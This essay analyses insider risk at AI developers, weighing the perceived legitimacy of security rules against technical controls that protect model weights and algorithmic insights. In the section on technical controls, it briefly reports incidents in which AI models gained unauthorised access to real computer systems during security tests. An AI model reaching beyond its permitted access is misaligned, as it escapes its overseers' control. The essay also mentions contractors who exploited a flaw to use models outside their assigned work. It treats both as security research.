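# Perceived legitimacy of security rules and insider risk inside AI developers

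## What AI developers guard, and the claim about legitimacy

Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold information that competitors, criminals and foreign governments want. Staff have access to much of it because they need it to do their jobs. An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm through that access, deliberately or through carelessness.

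Developers try to reduce insider risk with security rules, for example on who may open a file or what staff may discuss outside the office. They also use technical enforcement, meaning controls that prevent or limit an action whatever the person believes about the rule. The claim about legitimacy is that protection depends more on the rules' perceived legitimacy than on these controls. A rule has perceived legitimacy when the people subject to it believe that whoever made it had the right to, and that they should therefore follow it. How far the claim holds may depend on what a developer is protecting and from whom.

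### Weights, insights and dangerous knowledge

The most valuable single object at an AI developer is the file containing its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. In a study of how to secure weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) compared the cost of making them with the cost of using them. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure its designers fix before training, but might be able to work that out from the weights. The thief could then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

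Someone who has a large model's weights needs little equipment to run it. By October 2026 Meta had published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters (the individual learned numbers), and according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, it runs on two desktop computers. The size of the file does help the defender. At one byte per parameter, Muse Spark Open takes up about 0.8 terabytes, and according to RAND the largest models of 2024 were already terabytes in size. Copying that much data is easier to notice and block than copying a document, and most people who work with a model never need to read its weights in full. A leak cannot be undone, however, and RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

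Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how behind better AI systems, such as a change to the training procedure that gets the same performance from less computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says they are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. It concludes that cyber controls alone cannot protect them. Its main recommendation is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each person can reach only the part their work needs. RAND made a similar observation about model architecture two years earlier, noting that an engineer can leave with it memorised and that many more people need to know it than need access to the weights.

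Staff messages hold much of this know-how. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported that in early 2023 intruders got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology and took details of its design, though apparently no algorithms or training data. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, had entered Anthropic's Slack through weaknesses in third-party software. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely mainly on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In both cases, outsiders reached material that many employees read every day.

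Some of what developers know about their models could be dangerous in itself, such as what an unreleased model can do, where its safeguards fail, and what it has discovered. An employee can leak such a fact in one sentence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger model it did not plan to release, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. An employee who knew either fact beforehand could have leaked it in a text message.

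A sharper example came at the start of December 2026, when three US government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, issued another (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). Both urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The authorities thus chose to disclose that the discoveries exist but to withhold the discoveries themselves. Knowing that they exist is of some use to an attacker, because it shows that a search is worth the effort, but a hint about the method would be far more useful.

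### Five kinds of insider

An insider need not be an employee. Contractors at data-labelling companies, which prepare training material for AI developers, exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the models was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The flaw stayed open for several weeks until an outsider told Anthropic about it in April 2026, and Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Cleaners, cloud providers' technicians and visiting researchers can also be insiders if they have access to something worth protecting.

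An insider's motives matter more than their job title here, because a rule that restrains one person may not restrain another. A recruited or planted agent works for someone else, usually a foreign state or a competitor. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired. Developers apparently take this possibility seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA as foreign spies target AI laboratories.

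The self-interested thief is not directed by anyone else and takes information for personal gain, perhaps to sell it, get a better job or start a rival company. The aggrieved employee wants to hurt the employer or settle a score, for instance after being dismissed or passed over for promotion, and may have no financial motive.

Some insiders disclose information on grounds of conscience, because they think the public or a regulator ought to know what the company is doing. Such a disclosure can be a leak, whistleblowing or both. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of protected information to outsiders. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An engineer who takes a safety concern to the board is a whistleblower but has not leaked anything, while one who sends a confidential document about it to a newspaper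 may have done both.

The careless worker intends no harm but discusses work with a friend at another company, leaves a screen visible on a train or sends a document to the wrong mailing list. Such a slip can give away an entire algorithmic insight, but it is rarely enough by itself to leak model weights because the file is so large.

A person may fit more than one of these descriptions. A foreign intelligence service may well look first for a recruit who is in debt or angry with the company, and someone who discloses out of conscience may also have a grievance. The distinctions are still useful because the five types differ in what they think of the rules. A careless worker may agree with all the rules, while a planted agent arrives intending to break them.

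### The RAND security levels and the December 2026 ratings

The usual measure of how well a developer protects its weights comes from the same RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, listed 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated which attackers could manage each. From this they derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker that the protections can probably stop. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

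| Level | Attackers that the protections can probably stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups pursuing a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Operations of a kind that such agencies can mount more than 100 times a year |
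| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

RAND's scale first covers insiders at SL3. RAND excluded them from the threats that SL2 covers, but said they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An employee acting alone therefore falls under SL3. RAND classifies an attack by the resources behind the whole operation, so an employee recruited by a leading state, with that state's hackers and money in support, falls under SL4 or SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

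The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2, but less about each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed most about measures likely to harm a company's productivity, collaboration and culture. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

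On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that applied this scale to OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviews placed both companies at or just below level three (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026), according to two people who knew the results (Georgakopoulos, *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has since examined how the two developers protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

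Anthropic disputed the account, objecting that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, Faisal reports, adding that Reuters could not verify the Financial Times story. The objection has some force, since much of what SL3 requires, such as a programme for detecting insider threats, is hard to judge from outside. But Anthropic had itself conceded much of the point in a risk report published in August 2026, where it described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic has used the term sophisticated insider to mean an employee who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The company added that no leading developer met the higher standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

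RAND's definition of level three (SL3) groups disgruntled employees with criminals, though press coverage of the ratings focused on Chinese hackers and described it as the level that keeps out criminals. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a similar investment, but the measures only partly overlap. A developer just short of SL3 might therefore be strong against criminal gangs and weak against its own staff, or the reverse, and the published ratings do not distinguish between the two. For Anthropic, the August admission settles the question about sophisticated insiders. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner and comes from the two unnamed people and Rosen.

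The ratings also cover only model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have proposed a parallel set of five levels for protecting algorithmic insights. Formal compartmentalisation and insider-risk controls begin at the third level. A developer could be rated higher on one scale than on the other.

### The claim and its four premises

Moving up either scale means asking more of staff. Rosen's list of what the companies would have to do includes restricting employees' access to sensitive information, and Mehta reports that Rosen thinks such measures could slow model development. Researchers would have to work under rules that make their jobs harder, and what they think of those rules could affect how well the protections work. The claim about legitimacy starts from this possibility and comes in two forms.

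The strong form of the claim is that perceived legitimacy matters more than technical enforcement. If so, a developer with a fixed amount of effort would prevent more loss by getting staff to accept the rules than by adding controls. The weak form is that enforcement fails without legitimacy. Controls may prevent most losses, but they stop working once staff regard the rules as arbitrary, because people then find ways round them, share access to save time and keep quiet about what they notice. The weak form can be true while the strong form is false, if security needs both and legitimacy matters no more than enforcement. The strong form can also be true while the weak form is false, if legitimacy prevents more loss but controls still prevent some without it.

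The claim has four premises, one of which compares legitimacy with deterrence. Deterrence means that people follow rules because of how likely and how severe they expect punishment to be. Unlike technical controls, which prevent a forbidden act or limit the opportunity for it, deterrence leaves the act possible but threatens punishment.

1. Protection rests on acts that staff can perform or withhold. Such acts include reporting a suspicious approach from a supposed recruiter, declining to discuss work with a friend at a competitor, and refusing to lend a colleague one's access. The premise asserts that no control does these things in people's place, and that how much a developer loses depends heavily on whether staff do them.

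2. Perceived legitimacy drives those acts more than fear of punishment does. This is a statement about motives. It asserts that the belief that a rule deserves to be followed accounts for more of the protective behaviour in a workforce than the prospect of dismissal or prosecution does. Habit, pay and loyalty to colleagues may contribute too, and the premise does not rank them.

3. Perceived legitimacy also changes the conduct of the people who would do serious harm. Most employees never steal or leak anything important, and one person is enough to lose a model's weights. The premise asserts that the effect extends beyond the conscientious majority to the few who might otherwise take weights, sell an insight or publish a dangerous fact, so that some of them refrain or never form the intention.

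4. A developer can raise perceived legitimacy by means within its power. The most likely means is procedural justice, the fairness of how an organisation makes and applies its rules: whether staff have a say, whether managers apply the rules even-handedly and treat people with respect, and whether the reasons they give are honest. The premise asserts that staff's view of the rules responds to such treatment, and that opinions which an employer cannot change, for example about whether anyone should be building the technology at all, do not fix it in advance.

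## What it means to see a security rule as legitimate

Three of the four premises depend on perceived legitimacy, the belief that whoever made a rule had the right to make it and that one should therefore follow it. Someone who follows a rule because it is sensible, or because they could be fired for breaking it, may never have asked who had the right to make it.

### Weber, Beetham and Tyler

The German sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that people accept a system of rule because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders or because they trust its legality. Weber thought that belief in a system's legitimacy produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. Company security policies mostly rely on legality, meaning that staff accept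 a policy because the right person approved it in the usual way.

The criminologists Bottoms and Tankebe (2012) note in *Beyond Procedural Justice* that Weber's definition includes people who accept a ruler's claim out of self-interest, or because they feel helpless and see no alternative. They object that this leaves no way to distinguish people who recognise a ruler's right from people who have merely stopped resisting. Some writers on prisons call the second condition "dull compulsion". Prisoners may accept that somebody has to run the prison, and that the officers do run it, without granting the officers any moral authority. Employees can feel the same way about a security team.

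In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) raised a different objection, that if legitimacy is only a belief, social scientists cannot explain well why people hold it at one time and not at another. Beetham instead proposed three conditions for legitimacy, each with its own form of failure.

| Beetham's condition | Possible example at an AI developer | Name for its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Power-holders follow established rules | The security team restricts access under an approved policy | Illegitimacy |
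| Beliefs that both sides share justify those rules | Researchers and executives agree that a theft of weights would be dangerous | Legitimacy deficit |
| Subordinates show consent through their actions | A new employee signs a confidentiality agreement | Delegitimation |

A rule can develop a legitimacy deficit before anyone notices. Beetham's example was the British electoral system, which had lost legitimacy because its results increasingly diverged from the votes cast, although people's beliefs about representation had not changed. Similarly, a developer might tell its staff that a secrecy rule keeps dangerous knowledge from attackers, then also use it to avoid embarrassment. On Beetham's account, the rule would already be less legitimate, even if no employee had found out.

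Employees' belief in a security rule's legitimacy matters here because the question is what influences individual behavior. An employee who has not noticed a deficit in legitimacy will behave as before. Beetham's conclusion that researchers need not ask people whether they believe in an authority's legitimacy therefore goes too far for this question. His conditions are more useful here for explaining what that belief is based on and where it is likely to fail.

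The psychologist Tom Tyler applied the idea to workplaces in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (2005). He describes legitimacy as the view that an organisation is entitled to have its rules and policies obeyed. He also quotes a wider definition, on which legitimate actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by some group's standards. The premises need the narrower definition because the wider one includes simple agreement, and an employee can find a rule desirable without thinking that anyone had the right to impose it.

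### A reason that does not depend on what the rule says

Someone who accepts an authority has the same reason to follow each of its rules, whatever the rule says. Philosophers of law call such a reason content-independent, and *Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?* cites H. L. A. Hart's *Essays on Bentham* and Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* for the idea. Hart observed that a person may order many unrelated things and intend the order itself to be the reason for doing each of them. An employee who leaves a work laptop at home when travelling "because it's policy" is treating the rule this way, and could give the same reason for following a quite different policy.

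Raz argued that a legitimate order adds a reason to act and also replaces some of the reasons a person already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who sets homework and expects her instruction to give the students a reason to do it. A researcher who treats an access rule this way does not reconsider each evening whether the risk justifies the delay.

Raz also proposed that, for such deference to be justified, people must be likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by judging for themselves. A security team that knows of attacks it cannot describe to staff might meet this condition, because a researcher who wants the weights kept safe would do better to follow the team's rules than to guess at the threat. The team's case would be weaker where the researcher knows more than the team does, for instance about whether a technique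 is already public.

Philosophers dispute whether laws give people content-independent reasons. Klosko traces the idea back at least to Thomas Hobbes and examines it as an assumption, while Flanigan (2019) defends it in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?* Whoever is right, perceived legitimacy requires only that employees think a rule gives them such a reason.

One test of whether a person sees a rule as legitimate is whether they would follow it if they disagreed with it and nobody could find out. Someone who would still comply is not motivated by the rule's merits, fear of punishment or concern for their reputation. The test suits security because many protective acts, such as keeping quiet about work over dinner with a friend at another company, happen where the employer cannot see them.

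The test can mislead in both directions. A person may believe that a rule is legitimate and still break it when tempted, so failing the test shows only that any such belief is too weak to guide conduct on its own. A person may also pass for reasons other than believing the rule is legitimate, so those reasons need to be distinguished from legitimacy.

### Other reasons for following a rule

Perceived legitimacy differs from moral justification, because staff might accept a rule that hides a serious danger from the public or reject one that is entirely justified. Bottoms and Tankebe cite the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch for the point that an institution can be highly unjust even when the people under it approve of it. A developer may therefore improve its security by raising the perceived legitimacy of its rules without showing that they deserve acceptance.

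Agreeing with a rule is the attitude most easily confused with seeing it as legitimate, because both usually lead to the same behaviour. An employee who would never take model weights because they think theft is wrong agrees with the rule against it, and the company's authority may have no effect on their behaviour. The difference appears when the employee thinks a rule is mistaken. In *Bounded Authority*, Trinkner, Jackson and Tyler (2018) measured the two attitudes separately in a survey of 1,603 American adults about the police. Some questions asked about the duty to obey officers even when one disagrees with them, and others asked whether officers share one's sense of right and wrong. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.55, so the attitudes tend to go together but are not the same.

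Trust in managers is harder to separate from legitimacy. A researcher who trusts the head of security may comply with a rule despite disagreeing with it, assuming that the head of security knows something they don't. But this trust is confidence in someone's judgement and intentions, which the researcher could also have in a colleague with no authority. Staff may also accept that a new head of security is entitled to set rules before they have any reason to trust that person.

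Loyalty to the company or to colleagues supports a rule while the loyal person thinks the rule helps the company or those colleagues, but it can motivate breaking the rule when the rule seems to hinder them. Morale, meaning how people feel about their work, involves no belief about authority, and a team with high morale can still be careless.

People can follow a security rule out of habit even when no one is watching. Someone used to locking their screen whenever they stand up will do it whatever they think of the policy. But habit does not carry over to a new rule, whereas belief in the rule-maker's authority does. One way to tell them apart is to see whether people still comply when the rule changes.

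Fear of punishment fails the test, because punishment requires somebody to find out.

### The rule, the authority and the company's purpose

An employee can judge a single rule, the authority that issued it, or the organisation's purpose, and these judgements can differ. A researcher may think the company's work is worthwhile and its security team competent, yet regard a ban on discussing published papers as absurd. Another may have come to doubt that anyone should build more powerful models but still think the company is entitled to protect the ones it has.

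Staff may judge the legitimacy of the rule people follow in practice rather than the one in the policy document. Bottoms and Tankebe describe research on London's police in the early 1980s which found that officers followed "working rules" that could differ from the law, and kept up other rules for appearances. They suggest that a researcher in such a place would need to assess the legitimacy of the law and of police practice separately. If a developer's policy requires written approval for access to weights, but senior staff get access by sending a message, junior staff will probably judge the practice rather than the policy.

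The authority behind a security rule may be a security team, the executives or a government. A security team's standing partly depends on the executives behind it. *The anatomy of police legitimacy* makes a similar point about the police, whose claims to authority rely on others authorising and endorsing them. Staff may accept a rule from their employer that they would resent from a government. For example, a researcher might agree to keep a cryptographic discovery quiet until the company has warned those at risk, but deny that an intelligence agency has any right to demand a longer silence.

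People's opinion of one authority can affect their opinion of another. In the police survey, people who thought that officers shared their sense of right and wrong were more likely to think that the law did too. A survey at one point in time cannot show which opinion came first. If opinions of officers do affect opinions of the law, an overbearing security officer could lower employees' opinion of rules that the officer did not write.

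### How researchers measure fairness and legitimacy

Tyler divides procedural justice, or fairness in making and applying rules, in two ways. The first distinguishes the quality of decisions (whether they are neutral, factual and consistent) from the quality of treatment (whether people are treated with courtesy, respect and concern for their rights). The second distinguishes between what employees learn from the organisation's formal rules and what they learn from their own supervisor. Combining the two divisions gives four components.

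In *Armed, and Dangerous (?)*, Tyler, Callahan and Frost (2007) measured all four, along with legitimacy and its main rivals, among 209 American law enforcement officers and 210 soldiers serving in Iraq. Their questionnaire included these items.

| What the item measures | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | "People should follow organizational rules even if they think they are wrong" |
| Voluntary deference | How often do you "follow policies, even when you do not need to because no one will know"? |
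| Shared values | "I agree with the goals that define my work organization" |
| Sanctions | "If you were caught breaking a work rule, how much would it hurt you?" |
| Supervisor: decisions | "My supervisor's decisions are based on facts, not their personal biases" |
| Supervisor: treatment | "My supervisor listens when I express my views" |
| Organisation: decisions | "The rules are applied consistently across people and situations" |
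| Organisation: treatment | "The organization follows through on the promises it makes" |

Steven Blader and Tyler put similar questions to 540 employees of a multinational bank, as they describe in an article for NYU Stern, New York University's business school. They also asked how closely supervisors checked whether staff followed the rules, which separates the chance of detection from the severity of punishment. In a second study, of employees across many American industries, they obtained supervisors' ratings of some respondents, because people may misreport their own behaviour. But supervisors can hardly rate what employees do when nobody is watching, which is the behaviour the test is about.

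None of the items measures whether a person would follow a rule they thought was wrong when nobody could find out, though they cover disagreement and secrecy separately. The legitimacy scale covers disagreement, and one of its items covers secrecy, describing it as wrong to ignore a supervisor's decisions "even if you can get away with it". The deference scale covers secrecy but not disagreement. Because both scales concern following rules, some of the correlation between them may also come from their wording.

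The legitimacy scale is also broader than the definition. It includes the statement that organisations are most effective when people follow their supervisors' directives, which somebody could accept as a fact about efficiency. Most of its items concern employees and supervisors in general. A researcher could agree with every item and still think that a particular security team had no right to read private messages. A developer using such a survey would need to name the specific rule and authority in the questions.

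People also consider results when they judge whether procedures are fair. Among both the officers and the soldiers, all four components were linked to the overall rating of fairness. When Tyler and colleagues added the fairness of outcomes to the analysis, it had a stronger link to that rating than any of the four, followed by treatment by superiors. The respondents were volunteers, some of whom had recruited others, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But it would be unwise to expect a courteous explanation to make staff see a plainly unfair decision as fair.

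### Legitimacy is more than fair procedure

Bottoms and Tankebe argue that fair procedure is a very important part of legitimacy, but not all of it. Working from Beetham's conditions for legitimacy, they treat it as one value that rulers and ruled may share. Effectiveness is another. An authority that cannot do what it exists to do will lose its claim to obedience, even if it treats people fairly. For example, Anthropic has said that sophisticated insiders are outside the scope of its current safeguards, and a researcher there might reasonably ask what a burdensome rule achieves if it would not stop the people most able to steal the model weights.

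The survey of officers and soldiers gives their argument some support. Of the four workplace features that Tyler and colleagues compared (fair procedure, fair outcomes, favourable outcomes and pay), only fair procedure had a clear link to legitimacy. But the full analysis, which also included background characteristics, explained only 11% of the variation in legitimacy among the officers and 19% among the soldiers.

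Whether people see a security rule as legitimate may depend partly on what they already believe. Pyo, Marteache and Maxfield (2026), in *Examining the Links Between Procedural Justice, Bounded Authority, and Legitimacy*, showed 830 adults a video of a staged traffic stop. Those who already thought the police legitimate tended to see the same officer as fairer and more respectful of the limits of his authority. AI researchers who distrust their executives may likewise dismiss an honest reason for a new rule as an excuse.

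Bottoms and Tankebe also draw on prison research to show that outcomes matter more in a closed institution, where everyone soon hears how an incident ended. Similarly, news of an exception for a favoured team is likely to spread fast at an AI developer whose staff share a messaging service. Strict enforcement does not always solve the problem. In 1981 London police stopped and searched people intensively in Brixton to reduce street crime. The police and the black community there already distrusted each other, and the operation fell disproportionately on young black men, angered many black residents and destabilised local order. At the Maze prison in Northern Ireland, by contrast, officials conceded one demand after another to organised paramilitary prisoners. Bottoms and Tankebe conclude that good relations must include appropriate enforcement.

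A further objection is that procedural justice describes how an authority behaves, but people also care about what it regulates, when and where. In Trinkner and colleagues' account of bounded authority, people grant an authority power within limits and resent it when it exceeds them, even if it is courteous and impartial. People set these limits themselves, and they may be narrower or wider than the law's. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* likewise objects that the theory does not address when police should use their coercive power at all.

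In their survey, Trinkner and colleagues combined three judgements into an index of appropriate police behaviour. Respect for limits had the largest weight, at 0.46, followed by fair decisions at 0.38 and respectful treatment at 0.26. This ranking is uncertain because the researchers expected the three judgements to be so closely correlated that their effects would be hard to separate. Two of the three questions about limits also asked whether officers obey the law and respect people's rights, which is close to asking about legality. With limits included, the index explained 55% of the variation in whether people thought the police shared their values, up from 50%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that limits matter in addition to fair decisions and respectful treatment.

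Limits probably matter at least as much at work. Employees give their employer some control over their working day in return for pay, but few think that control extends to their friendships, personal phones or political opinions. Security rules at an AI developer can reach into all of these, because an algorithmic insight can leak through any conversation.

### Four employees

Suppose a developer requires a colleague's approval before anyone opens a folder of old training records. One researcher thinks the rule is silly and says so at meetings, but he always asks for approval, even late at night when a fault has disabled the controls and the logs. This suggests that he sees the rule as legitimate, but he may only be used to asking. If he asks because he thinks the security team is entitled to decide such things, he sees the rule as legitimate despite disagreeing with it. A new rule that he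 found equally silly would show whether his reason was legitimacy or habit, because he would not yet be used to following it.

His colleague also asks for approval every time, but only because the system logs each access. On an ordinary day nobody could tell them apart. She fails the test, and the company can rely on her only where it has a log. Logging may be enough to protect the folder, but what she learned from it is less safe, since no system records what she says to a former classmate who works for a competitor. She may even think that the security team has every right to make the rule, but if so, that belief is too weak to affect what she does.

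A third researcher would never copy model weights and accepts every restriction on them, including some he considers excessive. He has also seen a test result suggesting that an unreleased model is dangerous, and he does not accept that the company may keep the result secret. The same executives issued both rules, but he thinks their authority covers the company's property and not facts the public needs to protect itself. A survey that averaged his answers would show moderate perceived legitimacy, which would hide both his reliability about weights and the chance that he will disclose the result for reasons of conscience. The test result does not settle whether he is right, because disclosing it might help an attacker more than it helps the public.

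The last employee is devoted to the company. A supplier's engineer is struggling with a fault that could delay a launch, and she sends him a confidential design document to help him fix it faster. If she assumed that the rule against sharing such documents had an exception for emergencies, she misunderstood it, and a clear explanation would probably be enough. But if she knew there was no exception, thought the rule foolish in this case and expected nobody to notice, she fails the test out of loyalty. She would score highly on any question about shared goals, and her managers might consider her among the least likely to leak anything.

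## What technical controls protect without anyone's consent

The four employees' opinions of the rules mattered in that example because each of them could open a file, read a test result or send a document. Technical enforcement removes such opportunities, and an employee who cannot open a file cannot copy it, whatever she thinks of the restriction. The first premise, that protection depends on what staff choose to do, is therefore weakest where a developer can remove the opportunity from nearly everyone. Developers can come much closer to doing this with model weights than with algorithmic insights or dangerous facts.

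### Model weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could protect its model weights against the most capable states, which is the top security level on RAND's scale. The design combines central storage, a limit on outgoing data, approval by two people and protection built into the hardware. The standard is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it.

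Central storage means keeping the weights in as few places as possible. In the draft, they stay inside weight enclaves, which are single-site groups of isolated machines on a network with no outside connection. The developer trains models, runs them and examines their internal workings there, and the machines accept only code that it has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers write and try out code elsewhere on the network, so most of them could work with a model without being able to copy it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that RAND's second level already includes a simpler version, which keeps weights on servers and never on laptops.

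A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave should stop a theft of weights even if the other measures fail. At an illustrative limit of 10 kilobytes a second, sending out 0.8 terabytes, roughly the size of Muse Spark Open, would take about two and a half years, even if the thief used the whole connection. A page of notes describing a new training method would take less than a second, so the limit does almost nothing to protect insights.

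When an operation needs approval from two people, one bribed or angry employee cannot carry it out alone. Thiergart and colleagues require such approval for operations on weights, and at least one of the two people must belong to a small group of custodians. A developer can build the rule into its encryption by splitting a key so that neither person holds all of it. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important because private companies are limited in what they can find out about the people they hire.

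The protection a second person adds depends on how independently the two act. Suppose each would let through an improper request one time in a hundred. If they judge separately, both will do so one time in 10,000. If the second person signs whatever the first has signed, the rate is still one in a hundred. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose catalogue of controls the draft extends, suggests rotating these duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation may also reduce carelessness, but software cannot make the second person read the request.

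Hardware protection is meant to stop the administrators who run the machines from reading the data on them. The AI chips would decrypt the weights only inside themselves, refuse to run unauthorised code and resist physical tampering. Chips on sale today do only part of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and chip makers do not claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. A developer has to ask for such features years ahead, before the manufacturer finishes the design.

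The full design is still some way off, but developers use parts of it. Anthropic (2026) still publishes a set of non-binding plans from October 2024. It said at the time that many of them were already in place. Under these plans, nobody has permanent, high-level access to the weights. An employee who needs access gives a reason, confirms the request with a hardware key, gets a colleague's approval and receives temporary access with only the permissions needed. Researchers get tools that do not touch the weights directly, and fake weights serve as bait for intruders.

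Full isolation has proved harder. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, mostly to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, but they lacked matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

All these controls need people to operate them. Somebody signs the code, sets the limit on outgoing data and replaces failed machines, and somebody can usually grant an exception. The draft contains one exception, which allows transfers too large for the limit to leave an enclave on encrypted storage devices. Without it, a developer could hardly move a model between sites, but it also gives a few people a way around the limit. Less formal exceptions are probably more common. A team that is late with a launch might ask an administrator to raise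 the limit for a weekend, and the administrator might forget to lower it on Monday.

Configuration mistakes can leave a barrier open. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The incidents did not involve theft by an employee, but a thief could have used a similar gap.

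Audits catch some of these mistakes, and staff who notice something odd catch others if they report it. For instance, the contractors who exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work could have reported the flaw well before an outsider did.

For weights, then, the first premise holds for a small group but mostly not for the general workforce. At a developer with strong controls, most employees could not take the weights, so their opinion of the rules would matter little. The opinions of the custodians, the administrators and the people who approve exceptions would matter a great deal. A company-wide survey of perceived legitimacy would reveal little about their views, because there might be only a few dozen of them among thousands of staff.

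### Algorithmic insights

RAND's study of algorithmic insights, published in July 2026, took the method RAND had used to study model weights and applied it to know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, most of them in security. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. Before the workshop, the participants filled in worksheets on which attackers could manage each kind of attack and how well particular defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They then compared the ratings of attackers with the ratings of defences to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

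They identified 44 attack vectors, or distinct techniques an attacker might use to get at an insight. The earlier study had listed 38 of them. Three of the six new ones involve watching or listening from outside a building, through devices hidden inside it, or over somebody's shoulder. Two others are former employees taking knowledge with them and elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation so that the other person gives away more than they realise. The last is tampering with a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets.

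The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning attacks that work through people, as the most serious threat. These attacks include bribery, seduction, elicitation and the use of former employees. The participants also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords, wrong settings, former employees and staff who fall for a trick. Attacks on these weaknesses succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake.

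This supports the first premise, but it is expert opinion about feasibility, not a count of developers' losses. Three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence attacks, and only one was an expert in AI research. The remedy for a threat that works through people also doesn't necessarily have to depend on their attitudes. Compartmentalisation, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend above all, limits what a person can give away whether or not they respect the rules.

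Their five insight security levels, which are cumulative like the levels for weights, ask progressively more of staff.

| Insight security level | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | Informal need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Formal compartments, sensitivity labels, screening of new staff, software that looks for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
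| 4 | Encryption between compartments, access only in pairs or teams, reporting of relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | No shared staff between the top compartments, government-style clearance, no remote work on insights, living quarters on site |

Most of the measures added at the first two levels would hardly disturb a researcher's day. The constraints become noticeable at the third level and reach into private life at the fourth. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and about the importance of compartmentalisation and personnel security. They disagreed sharply about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration or the company's culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have major drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified those drawbacks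 in a particular organisation.

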